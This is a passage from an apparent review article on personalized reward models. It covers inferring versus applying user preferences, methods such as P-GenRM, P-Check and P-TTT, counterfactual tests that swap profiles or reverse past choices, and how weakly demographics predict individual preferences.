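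A personalized reward model therefore needs two abilities: inferring what the user wants and applying a preference once it is known. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the two mathematically. Let c be what the user wants and ĉ the model's guess. Δ_c is the true difference in value between the two answers for someone who wants c, and Δ̂ is the model's estimate of that difference. Then

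|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the preference. The second is how far its estimate moves because it inferred ĉ instead of c. Some incorrect inferences don't change the ranking. For example, a model that wrongly infers that the nurse is in a hurry will still rank the short reply first.

The wording of a preference affects how much of the difficulty lies in inferring it and how much in applying it. In an extreme case that Pitis and colleagues describe, the text names the better answer, so applying it is trivial and all the difficulty lies in knowing what to write. A high score with a very specific preference is therefore weak evidence that the model could have inferred that preference.

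### Applying a written preference

Pitis and colleagues built a data set called RPR, short for "reasonable preference reversal," to test whether a model can apply a stated preference, without also testing whether it can infer one. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers and two criteria, one favoring each answer. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the first answer covered nutrition and history, the second covered economics, and each criterion matched one of these approaches. Models judge the same two answers under each criterion, so a model that ignores the criterion scores about 50%.

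A second version replaces the criterion with a short scenario in which a student is writing either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. For a third version, the researchers wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the answers as each user would. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
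| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| UltraRM, a 13B reward model | 52 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 74.6 |
| Mistral RM, a 7B reward model | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| The same, fine-tuned on RPR | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |

(The "no context" column applies to the criterion and scenario versions.)

Accuracy falls as the text becomes less specific. Human checkers agreed with at least 95 of 100 labels in the first two versions, so the models' errors there are real. The profile labels are less certain, because GPT-4 Turbo matched its own choices only 73.8% of the time.

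The criterion version is easy by design. Only one of the two answers covers the requested topic, so the task is close to textual entailment, as it was when Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the true rubric aspects.

Other test sets supply a written preference, but the ranking does not depend on it. Pitis and colleagues tested models on Preference Bench, which comes with written criteria. The models scored between 80% and 95% without seeing the criteria, and adding them changed the scores by between −0.4 and +2.2 points.

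Applying a stated preference is much harder when it conflicts with general quality. The researchers took real choices from Chatbot Arena and told the models to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would favor the user's original choice less than half the time. UltraRM still favored it 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo favored it 39.3% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 51.8%. Nobody would make this request in practice, but the result suggests that some reward models follow a stated preference mainly when they don't have to mark down an answer they would otherwise rate highly. This may affect the network engineer who wants a terse list.

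### Inferring one from past behavior

Few users write down their preferences in full. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for style preferences, is based on the observation that people usually reveal these preferences through interaction. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) covers preferences that users express more or less directly. Some are mentioned explicitly during a conversation, while others are implied by a rhetorical question, a metaphor or an experience that the user recounts over several sessions.

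To measure how much accuracy is lost when a user's profile must be inferred, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a simulated user's profile from some of that user's choices. Their fine-tuned model then used this profile to predict the user's other choices.

| Profile supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
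| The true profile | 80.3% |

Having to infer the profile from eight choices lowers the score by almost 11 points, and inferring it from 32 lowers the score by 4. Real people's profiles should be harder to infer, and many people supply fewer than 32 choices.

Another of their experiments uses real user choices from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 read a prompt with its two answers and guessed a possible context for the question, which raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had picked, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. That context may reveal the choice, so 90.9% is best read as an upper limit. Still, the model could clearly make good use of the right context when given it.

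More recent models also have trouble inferring preferences. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which tests assistants rather than reward models, variants of GPT-5 reached only 40% to 55% accuracy when they had to infer preferences from hints in past conversations. Accuracy was lower for preferences that run against a stereotype. *RMGAP* (2026) tests inference in reward models, using fixed answers. It takes four answers in different styles and, for each one, rewrites the prompt so that this answer fits best, without naming the style.

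### P-GenRM writes a rubric for each question

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to write out the inferred preference before applying it. The model judges in five steps.

1. The model reads the question, both answers and three of the user's past choices, picked at random.
2. It writes a persona that fits this kind of question, followed by a rubric of weighted criteria.
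3. It scores each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion and adds up the weighted scores.
4. It repeats this several times, with a new persona and rubric each time, and averages the results.
5. It also scores the answers using the preferences of similar users and adds their average to the user's own.

The researchers find similar users by sorting everyone into 50 groups based on the preferences the model inferred for them. The user's own average and the similar users' average get equal weight, regardless of how many values go into each.

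P-GenRM is trained partly to infer users' stated preferences from their past choices. First, OpenAI's o3 model reads a user's stated wishes and past choices and writes example evaluations, which P-GenRM learns to imitate. In the next stage, P-GenRM gets only the past choices. It earns 1 point for ranking the answers correctly and up to half a point for covering the wishes it was not given, as rated by another language model. If a user has stated no wishes, a model generates plausible ones from their choices. In the last stage, the pairs are harder and only the ranking earns points.

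The table shows accuracy in percent on PersonalRewardBench, the filtered collection from Ryan's team. Standard errors are about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and mostly below 1 point on PRISM.

| Method | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 56.4 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Judge, demographics | – | – | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Judge, past choices | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
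| Judge, told to write a persona and rubric | 62.2 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 67.2 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | 72.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9 | – | 68.1 | – |

With a single rubric, P-GenRM beats the fine-tuned reward model that receives no information about the user by 2 to 5.5 points. SynthesizeMe's gain is much smaller. But P-GenRM also generates reasoning before it scores and is trained differently, so its lead can't be attributed to conditioning on the user alone. Measuring the effect of conditioning would require a version of P-GenRM trained without any user history.

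The paper reports something close to a user-specific gain. With eight rubrics based on the user's own history, the 8B model scored 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM. With eight similar users' preferences instead, it scored 66.9% and 57.7%. These differences of 6.7 and 8.1 points are strong evidence that the model's rankings depend on whose history it receives. However, 57.7% is well below the score of the reward model with no user information, so part of the gap comes from other people's preferences making the model less accurate.

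Borrowing from similar users helps only slightly more than using more of the user's own rubrics. Combining 16 of the user's rubrics with eight similar users beat using 32 of the user's own by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, though at a lower cost. With 16 similar users, accuracy fell slightly below the level reached with a single rubric.

The reward for covering unseen stated wishes also has only a small effect on accuracy. Removing it from a version without the last training stage lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.1 on PRISM, while removing the reward for correct rankings lowered it by 2.0 and 2.9 points.

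The effect of adding user history is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues trained models with one, two, three and four past choices per user, and these scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on Chatbot Arena. They argue that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern. But the score rose 8 points with the third choice and did not rise with the fourth, which doesn't look like steadily growing knowledge of a person. With two choices, the model still did worse than the reward model with no user information.

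P-GenRM also ranked six language models by the quality of their answers to LaMP-QA questions. Its average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, slightly above the 0.619 of a general model almost 30 times its size. With only six models to rank, the correlation can change only in steps of about 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third, so the two were practically tied.

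### P-Check weights its criteria

P-GenRM writes the rubric with both answers in its input, so it could favor one first and then choose criteria to justify it. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) avoids this by having a separate model write a checklist from only the question and a summary of the user's preferences.

Before building it, they tested how well language models infer criteria, using 100 PRISM users. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one checklist that justified the answer the user had chosen and another that justified the rejected one. Judges that saw the user's history did little better than chance at identifying the user's checklist. This may be partly because the history didn't contain enough information to decide, since people had checked that both checklists were plausible given that history.

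Judges predicted choices notably better with the correct checklist, but only slightly better with a persona based on the same information. The checklist came from other pairs for the same user and question. However, a PRISM question has at most four answers, so those pairs can include an answer that is also in the test.

To train the checklist writer, the researchers start from recorded choices. A language model summarizes each user's preferences, then lists criteria that the chosen answer meets and the rejected one doesn't. Many of these criteria just describe a good answer. To find the personal ones, the researchers pick three users with very different tastes and have a language model answer the same question for each. They put these answers in a comparison set with the rejected one.

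Another model scores every answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. If s⁺ is the chosen answer's total and s⁻ is the average total of the comparison set, the weight of criterion k depends on

(s⁻ / s⁺ without k) − (s⁻ / s⁺ with k).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 9 for brevity and 8 for accuracy, and the comparison answers average 3 and 8. The ratio of the comparison total to the chosen total is 11/17, or 0.65. Each criterion's value is the amount the ratio rises when that criterion is removed. Removing brevity raises the ratio to 8/8, so brevity's value is 0.35. Removing accuracy lowers it to 3/9, so accuracy's value is negative and the method sets it to zero. This user also cares about accuracy, but that doesn't distinguish her from other users.

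The method turns these values into three labels: essential, important and optional. A 3B model learns to write the labelled checklist. A judge then scores each answer on every item, with a weight of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The table gives accuracy in percent with an 8B judge. All the trained methods learned only from PRISM users. BESPOKE is a separate benchmark with chat and search histories.

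| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the user's history | 52.8 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | 62.7 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| P-Check | 65.1 | 61.6 | 75.5 |
| P-Check without other users' answers | 63.5 | 59.6 | 72.2 |
| P-Check without weighting | 60.0 | 58.5 | 66.7 |

Averaged over two judge sizes and three data sets, P-Check raises the judge's accuracy from 53.2% to 63.6%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. Seo and Lee report this as a relative improvement of 19.61%. The baseline judge already has the user's history, so the gain doesn't come from adding that history.

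Their comparison omits a fine-tuned reward model with no user information, which has been the hardest baseline to beat. Such models scored 63% to 64% on PRISM in tests by Ryan's and Zhang's teams, close to P-Check's 65.1%. P-Check's advantage is clearer on the two data sets it was not trained on, where the fine-tuned alternatives do poorly.

Removing other users' answers lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points, less than removing the criteria weights does. This drop suggests that contrasts between people help the model find personal criteria. A more direct test would be to write the checklist from another user's summary and measure how much accuracy falls.

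### Self-descriptions and demographics

Zhang and colleagues used o3 as a personalized judge on a 15% sample of PRISM, comparing participants' demographics, self-descriptions and stated wishes for AI behavior as its input.

| Information supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Ratings of how much qualities such as factuality matter | 63.6% |
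| Persona inferred by the model | 64.0% |
| Stated wishes for AI behavior | 64.2% |
| Persona, wishes and ratings together | 66.2% |

Self-descriptions did no better than demographics. The paper's example self-description begins "I value honesty and integrity above all," which is of little use for choosing between two honest answers. Wishes about AI behavior beat demographics by only 0.9 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

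The gains over the baseline in the top row are hard to interpret. The baseline has no user information, while the printed prompts for demographics, self-descriptions, wishes and ratings also include some of the user's past choices. On PRISM, past choices alone raised the Llama judges' accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The gains from those four types of information are smaller, so past choices could account for all of them. Comparing the four with each other is safer, and shows no large advantage for a preference in the user's own words.

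### Where statements fail

Many stated preferences are too vague to show which of two reasonable answers a user would prefer. One participant, for example, wanted an AI model to be "kind and respectful" and truthful. Other preferences are hard to put into words. Seo and Lee say a checklist may miss tone, pacing and "feel".

Even a clear statement is usually incomplete. A user who asks for "short answers, no jargon" hasn't said which reply is better when the short one is full of jargon and the long one has none. Priorities also change with the question. Zhang and colleagues show two rubrics for one user, who had asked for correct information and a willingness to discuss philosophy. For a music recommendation, the rubric gave 10% of the weight to creativity and depth and none to philosophical engagement. For a question about moral responsibility, philosophical engagement got 15% and creativity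 was no longer a separate criterion. The user never stated these weights, so the model had to infer them.

People also make choices that contradict their general preferences. Seo and Lee report a failure in which P-Check's summary described a user who liked direct, factual answers. The user then asked whether animals go to heaven or hell. P-Check produced a checklist about scientific consensus and empirical evidence and favored a neutral reply about differing religious views, but the user had preferred the reply that began, "I would say they go to a happy place." A language model wrote that summary, but someone who had explicitly asked for factual answers might easily have made the same choice. A benchmark based on recorded choices would then penalize a reward model for following the user's instructions.

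An LLM judge can also reward an answer merely for mentioning the user's profile. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, several open-weight judges gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such answers lower scores. These mentions made little difference to human annotators.

Sometimes a preference is still valid but the situation calls for setting it aside. A person who likes short answers may need every step when asking how to use an emergency injection. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether assistants can recognize such situations. It keeps the preference, the request and four candidate replies the same, and changes only the situation. An assistant passes only if it follows the preference in one situation and departs from it in the other.

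## Experiments that change the user information and keep the responses fixed

Researchers can test a reward model much as *PairPref* tests assistants, by keeping the question and the two answers fixed and changing only the user information the model receives. If the ranking changes, the general quality of the answers can't be the reason.

| Change to the user information | What a different ranking shows |
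|---|---|
| Remove it | The information matters somehow, perhaps only as worked examples of the task |
| Replace it with another user's | It matters whose information it is, though the two users may also ask about different subjects |
| Change one attribute, such as age | The model links that attribute to the answers |
| Reverse the recorded choices | The model responds to which answers the user chose, since the past questions and answers stay the same |

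When the labels are recorded choices, researchers can measure the conditioning gain by removing the user information and the user-specific gain by replacing it. The other two changes usually create a user who doesn't exist, so researchers must either count how often the ranking changes or have a rule for what that user would prefer.

### Two users with opposite preferences

Suppose a test includes every pair of answers twice, once for a user who prefers answer A and once for a user who prefers answer B. A model that ignores the user ranks the answers the same way both times, so it is right once and wrong once, and its accuracy is exactly 50% no matter how well it recognizes good writing. The only exception is ties, which lower the score if the test counts them as errors.

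A model that responds to the user may change its ranking and be right for both users, or change it and be wrong for both. Its accuracy is therefore

50% + ½ × (share of pairs right for both − share of pairs wrong for both).

If the ranking changes on 40 of 100 pairs, and the model is right for both users on 30 of them and wrong for both on 10, it scores 60%. A score reliably above 50% shows that the user information changed some rankings in the right direction.

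The RPR data set from Pitis and colleagues follows this design, with two criteria in place of two users. A model can score near 50% on average and still favor some users. Without seeing a profile, Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned model averaged close to 50% across five invented users, but scored 78.0% for one and 31.3% for another, because its default preferences happened to suit the first. Adding the true profile raised these scores to 91.8% and 81.5%, with the largest gain for the user whom the default preferences suited least.

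Simulated users make this design easy to arrange. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a small data set about pets in which two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. The users disagree on only one of the six possible pairings, so a model that ignored the user could still be right 92% of the time if all six were equally common. The researchers therefore made a second version that keeps only the disputed pairs.

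They also created UF-P-2, a data set with two types of user, one favoring helpfulness and the other honesty. According to *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025), it leaves out pairs that both types would label identically. UF-P-4 adds two more types, who favor instruction following and truthfulness, and leaves out only the pairs on which all four agree. When three of the four types prefer the same answer, a model that ignores the user can be right 75% of the time, so the baseline for UF-P-4 is above 50%.

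If each pair appears once with each label, a reward model without user information must score about 50%, so its score can be used to check whether a test has this design. The model of this kind that Wang and colleagues trained scored 49.9% on UF-P-2. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports 62% for the same kind of model on a data set also called UF-P-2, so that version must differ in some way. The paper's own method scores 63% to 64%, which is only about 1 point above the model without user information, the right baseline, though it is about 13 points above guessing.

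### Changing a profile that describes a real user

The tests described so far use invented preferences. Hong and colleagues instead compared a reward model's rankings with real users' choices while changing the profiles it was given. A placebo that added text but no information changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facets of the profile changed it by 7.26 points. The effect therefore depends on what the added text says.

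The effect of the profile depends on how the two answers differ. The researchers sorted their 800 pairs by whether the better answer recognized the user's current state, inferred an underlying need, adapted to a preferred style or respected a long-term preference. Adding the true profile raised the model's accuracy by 14 points on the style pairs and 6 points on the long-term preference pairs, but didn't change it on the other two groups. Reversing the whole profile changed accuracy on the style pairs by 17.36 points. Changing expertise alone changed it by 10.96 points, while changing geography had almost no effect.

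The researchers then ran a stricter test of whether the model treats technical proficiency consistently and found no significant effect (a difference of −2.3 points over 258 pairs). They conclude that the model is sensitive to the content of a profile but doesn't necessarily interpret every facet correctly.

The placebo tests an empty profile. Hong and colleagues also tested a scrambled profile, which describes the wrong person. Chatbots had answered each question twice, with and without the user's profile. The reward model preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it was given no profile and in 54.8% when it was given the true one. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this 7.7-point shift. This supports their conclusion that the match between user and profile matters, but the other 43% of the shift occurred even with the scrambled profile. Perhaps any description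 of a person makes the model more favorable to answers that look tailored. Among users who rarely click like or dislike, the true match explained only 34% of the shift.

Experiments that swap real people's past choices, rather than profiles, have given mixed results. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no user-specific gain, but the gain was clear for P-GenRM.

### Replacing one record with a matched one

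A random stranger's history can be useless just because it covers other subjects, as probably happened in LaMP-QA. *Less Is Personal* separates the effect of subject from that of taste by matching individual records. It tests a language model that labels or writes text as a particular user would, but the method could be adapted to reward models.

Each record has a context, such as an article, and an action, such as the headline the user gave it.

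1. Calculate how probable the language model makes the user's actual text, given a profile of several records.
2. Remove one record and calculate the probability again. The drop is that record's contribution.
3. Fill the gap with another user's record that has a similar context, and measure its contribution in the same way.
4. Set any negative contribution to zero, then subtract the average contribution of the matched records from that of the user's own.

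The researchers match strangers' records to the user's by task, context, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date. They don't match on what the user did, because that would select strangers with the same tastes and hide the difference they want to measure. A profile also gets credit only if it does better than no profile. Otherwise, a harmful profile could look personal just because strangers' records did more harm.

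The table shows how much each profile raises the log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the user's actual text, compared with using no profile.

| Profile supplied | Gain over no profile |
|---|---|
| The user's own records | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Records with the actions shuffled | 0.018 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

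Of the 0.041, 0.029 appears to be specific to the user when the comparison is with random records, but only 0.017 when it is with matched records. Using random records therefore makes the user-specific part look about 1.7 times as large. The researchers found acceptable matches for 87.5% of records. They describe the result as a replacement effect for one fixed language model, not as the causal effect of a user's preferences.

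In a test of a reward model, the best match for a user's past choice would be another person's choice between the same two answers. Reversing the user's choices simulates a person who saw the same answers and always chose the other one.

### Reversing the recorded choices

Kim and Kim used this invented opposite to examine VPL, a method that compresses a user's past choices into a vector, which the reward model uses to score answers. They reversed every choice in the history and compared the two vectors. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the pets data, the vector's average value changed sign, as one might hope. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vector hardly changed, so it barely distinguished users with opposite tastes. The smaller model predicted 99.7% of choices correctly and the larger one 75.3%.

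They give two likely causes. Noisy choices are hard to compress into a vector, and the part of the model that scores answers can already do fairly well from the question and answer alone, so it learns not to use the vector. Their remedy, training the model to give opposite users opposite vectors, raised accuracy on UF-P-4 from about 57% to 62%. But a vector that varies between users isn't necessarily useful. On UF-P-2, the 3-billion-parameter model with VPL scored 62.0% when none of the vector's entries varied and 62.4% when 88% of them did.

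Wang and colleagues tested models that receive a user's past choices as text. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), on each of three datasets, UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. Each test case has four past choices, with answers labelled "chosen" and "rejected," and a new pair of answers to rank. The researchers swapped labels in the history and left every question and answer unchanged.

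Not every swap should change the prediction. If the user merely preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, reversing that choice says little about their taste in other matters. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only swaps that pass three checks:

- The original history clearly implies which new answer the user prefers.
- At least one user in the data set could have made the altered choices.
- Every user who could have made them prefers the other new answer.

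In UF-P-2, the two types of user disagree on every pair. Changing only one of the four choices creates a history that neither type could have produced, so the only valid swap reverses all four. UF-P-4 can also allow partial swaps.

The flip rate covers only cases that the model got right with the original history. For each case, the researchers calculated the share of valid swaps that changed the prediction, then averaged these shares so that cases with many valid swaps didn't count for more. A model that tracked the choices perfectly would score 100%, and one that chose at random after each swap would score 50%.

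The average flip rate was 14.05%. In about 86% of cases, the models made the same prediction for a user with the opposite preferences.

### How a model can use the history and miss the choices

Training accuracy suggests that the models made at least some use of the history, despite the low flip rate. On UF-P-2, adding the past choices raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its own training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, and the Llama model's from 49.55% to 99.81%.

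These findings are compatible because the history includes past questions and answers as well as the user's choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on easier cues in those questions or answers. The design of the data shows how this could work. Without a history, two training cases with the same answers and opposite labels look identical, so no model can get both right. Adding a history makes the cases distinguishable, even if the model ignores which past answers the user chose. The four past choices come from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million combinations, so almost every training case has its own set of past questions. A model could therefore memorize which answer goes with each set.

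If the models memorized their training data in this way, they should do poorly on new cases, and they did. The Qwen model scored 97.06% on its training data but 53.33% on the test set, where the Llama model scored 51.88%. The researchers don't test the memorization explanation directly. One test would be to train a model on histories with randomly assigned labels, because a model that still reached 97% on its training data could not have done so by learning from the choices.

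They also tested an added instruction that explained the labels and asked the model to favor answers with the traits of the chosen answers. With this instruction, the Qwen model's flip rate on UF-P-2 rose from 6.83% to 8.98%, and its test accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On UF-P-4, its flip rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17%, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Models this small may be poor at following such an instruction, and a current large model may behave differently. Size is probably not the whole explanation, though. Jin, Li and colleagues, in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, also used a design in which either answer can be right, depending on the user. They found that off-the-shelf language models struggled to infer preferences from past feedback, and that fine-tuning was almost necessary. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters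 did better than the off-the-shelf ones.

### Writing past choices into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, P-TTT, uses each of a user's past choices to change some of the model's weights for that user, rather than relying on the model to work out what "chosen" and "rejected" mean. The shared weights don't change, so one user's updates don't carry over to the next.

The method changes a weight matrix, W, in some of the model's layers. When the model processes an answer, it produces a vector at the last token that summarizes the question and the answer. Call this vector k⁺ for the answer the user chose and k⁻ for the one they rejected. Another vector, v, comes from the reward head and represents a direction associated with higher rewards. Each past choice changes the matrix to

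W + ηv(k⁺)ᵀ − ηv(k⁻)ᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step. The added term links the chosen answer to a higher reward, and the subtracted term links the rejected answer to a lower one. When a new answer with vector k arrives, the updated matrix gives

Wk + η(k⁺·k − k⁻·k)v.

The products k⁺·k and k⁻·k measure how similar the new answer is to the chosen and rejected answers. The layer's output moves toward higher reward if the new answer is more like the chosen one, and toward lower reward if it is more like the rejected one. Four past choices give four such adjustments, which add up.

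Reversing a choice swaps k⁺ and k⁻ and so reverses the adjustment. For a simplified model with one layer, the researchers prove that reversing the whole history shifts the difference between the two new answers' rewards by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose the shared model scores answer A 0.4 higher than B, and the user's history shifts the difference by 1 in favor of B. B then leads by 0.6. With the history reversed, A leads by 1.4, so the ranking changes. If A starts 2 ahead instead, it leads by 1 with the original history and by 3 with the reversed one, so the ranking stays the same. A method that responds to every label can therefore still have a flip rate below 100%.

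P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%. Because the method responds to the labels by design, accuracy on new cases is more informative. The table gives this accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen: UF-P-2 | Qwen: UF-P-4 | Qwen: PersonalLLM | Llama: UF-P-2 | Llama: UF-P-4 | Llama: PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Past choices as text | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
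| MRM, which fine-tunes a few weights per user | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT does best in every column, and on UF-P-2 it beats providing past choices as text by more than 20 points. Another experiment shows that the choices themselves matter. The researchers kept the temporary weights but replaced the update with one designed for next-word prediction. The past questions and answers could still influence the weights, but the update no longer treated chosen and rejected answers as opposites. With Qwen, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%.

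When the weights already contained the history, adding it as text changed accuracy by less than half a point on each of the three data sets. Without that text, the method runs 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as one that supplies past choices as text.

All the users in these experiments are simulated. Each type of user in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 follows one column of GPT-4's ratings. In UF-P-2, the method has to distinguish only two types, and both appear in training. PersonalLLM is harder because half of its test cases come from 20 users who were not in the training data, but the paper gives only the combined accuracy.

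The label-reversal test needs simulated users, because checking its results requires a complete list of possible users and their preferences. Researchers could reverse a PRISM participant's choices and see whether the prediction changes, but they couldn't be sure that it should. If the participant had always picked accurate answers over false ones, the reversed history would describe someone who wants to be misinformed, and a good reward model might well keep its ranking.

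### When the change comes from a stereotype

A changed ranking shows that the reward model used the user information, but the model may have used it wrongly. For example, the retired network engineer always picks the terse list. If the model ranks the plain steps first when his age is given as 70 and the terse list first when it is given as 30, it is sensitive to age, but perhaps only because of a stereotype. The ranking at age 70 is wrong for him, but a count of changed rankings would record a success.

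The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' result for expertise. Their profiles consist of demographic and behavioral categories, such as schooling and how heavily someone uses AI. A large change in accuracy shows that the model connects these categories with a preferred style and that the connection holds for many test users, but not that the model can recognize the users for whom the connection doesn't hold.

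Swapping whole profiles has the same weakness. If researchers replace a 70-year-old who picks plain steps with a 30-year-old who picks terse lists, a model that relies on age and a model that relies on past choices will both correctly change their rankings. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to vary age and past choices separately. A model that relies only on age keeps its ranking when only the choices change, and a model that relies only on past choices keeps its ranking when only the age changes. Researchers would still need labels from real people with each combination, including 70-year-olds who want the terse list.

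## Demographic attributes: individual preferences or group averages

Knowing a user's age, education or occupation can improve a reward model's rankings only to the extent that these attributes predict preferences. Most of the evidence on how well they do comes from surveys and rating tasks, though one recent study looks at what people say they want from an AI model.

### How much attributes explain

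Researchers usually measure such a link by the share of variance it explains, or R². R² is 0% if people's attributes don't help predict their answers and 100% if they fully determine them. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated R² for ten data sets in which several people rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Their regression separates differences between texts from differences between raters. The raters' attributes explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance, with the highest figure coming from a data set that also recorded attitudes and habits. Differences between the texts explained far more, over 70% in one case.

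For contrast, they ran a similar analysis of how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and attributes explained 72% of the variance. Those attributes also included attitudes and behavior, so age, sex and education alone would explain less.

To see what such percentages mean, suppose two equally large groups choose between answers A and B, and the choices split evenly overall. If group membership explains 10% of the variance, 66% of one group and 34% of the other choose A, so guessing a person's choice from their group is right 66% of the time. The guess is right 56% of the time if group membership explains 1.4% of the variance, and 92% of the time if it explains 72%.

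Hu and Collier then tested whether language models use the attributes they are given well. They picked 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, some easy to predict from attributes and some hard, and had models answer as each of 600 respondents. The best model captured about 81% of the variance that a regression could explain. On questions where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, though, the models often captured almost nothing. On this evidence, strong models can use informative attributes reasonably well, and the main problem is that attributes are seldom informative.

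In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) study preferences about AI answers more directly than votes or toxicity ratings do. They coded 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI model should behave and compared them across groups. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for warmth and friendliness. People with a graduate or professional degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness. Participants from Germanic Europe were 21.4 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty.

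These differences are useful for studying groups, but they are of little use for predicting what one person wants. About 23% of participants asked for warmth. If half of all participants were men, a gap of 12.5 points means that roughly 17% of men and 29% of women asked for it, so the best guess for any individual man or woman is that they didn't. Gender would explain about 2% of the variance. A reward model could reasonably use gender to choose between two answers with nearly equal scores, but not for much more.

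The figures are also rough. Two people coding the same statements agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49), and someone who didn't mention warmth may still like it. The researchers describe the regressions as exploratory.

### Simulated respondents and the people they stand for

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, measured how a demographic profile affects models' predictions of individual people's survey answers. Two models predicted US respondents' answers to 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, covering more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Each model made each prediction once with a profile of up to eight attributes and once without one.

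| Model | Exact matches, no profile | Exact matches, profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The profile made little difference on most questions, and the largest increases and decreases came from a few. Among groups of people, the biggest changes were mostly in small ones, where chance has a large effect. For the four farm owners, for example, the profile raised Qwen's accuracy by 6 points and lowered Llama's by 2. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do with a profile.

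Better models can still miss individuals in a way that averages don't reveal. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models simulate people with given attributes on 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

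(distance within which 95% of real people find a simulated person) / (distance within which 95% of real people find another real person).

A value of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another sample of real people would. The measure uses the 95th percentile, so it focuses on the people who are hardest to cover, those with unusual combinations of answers.

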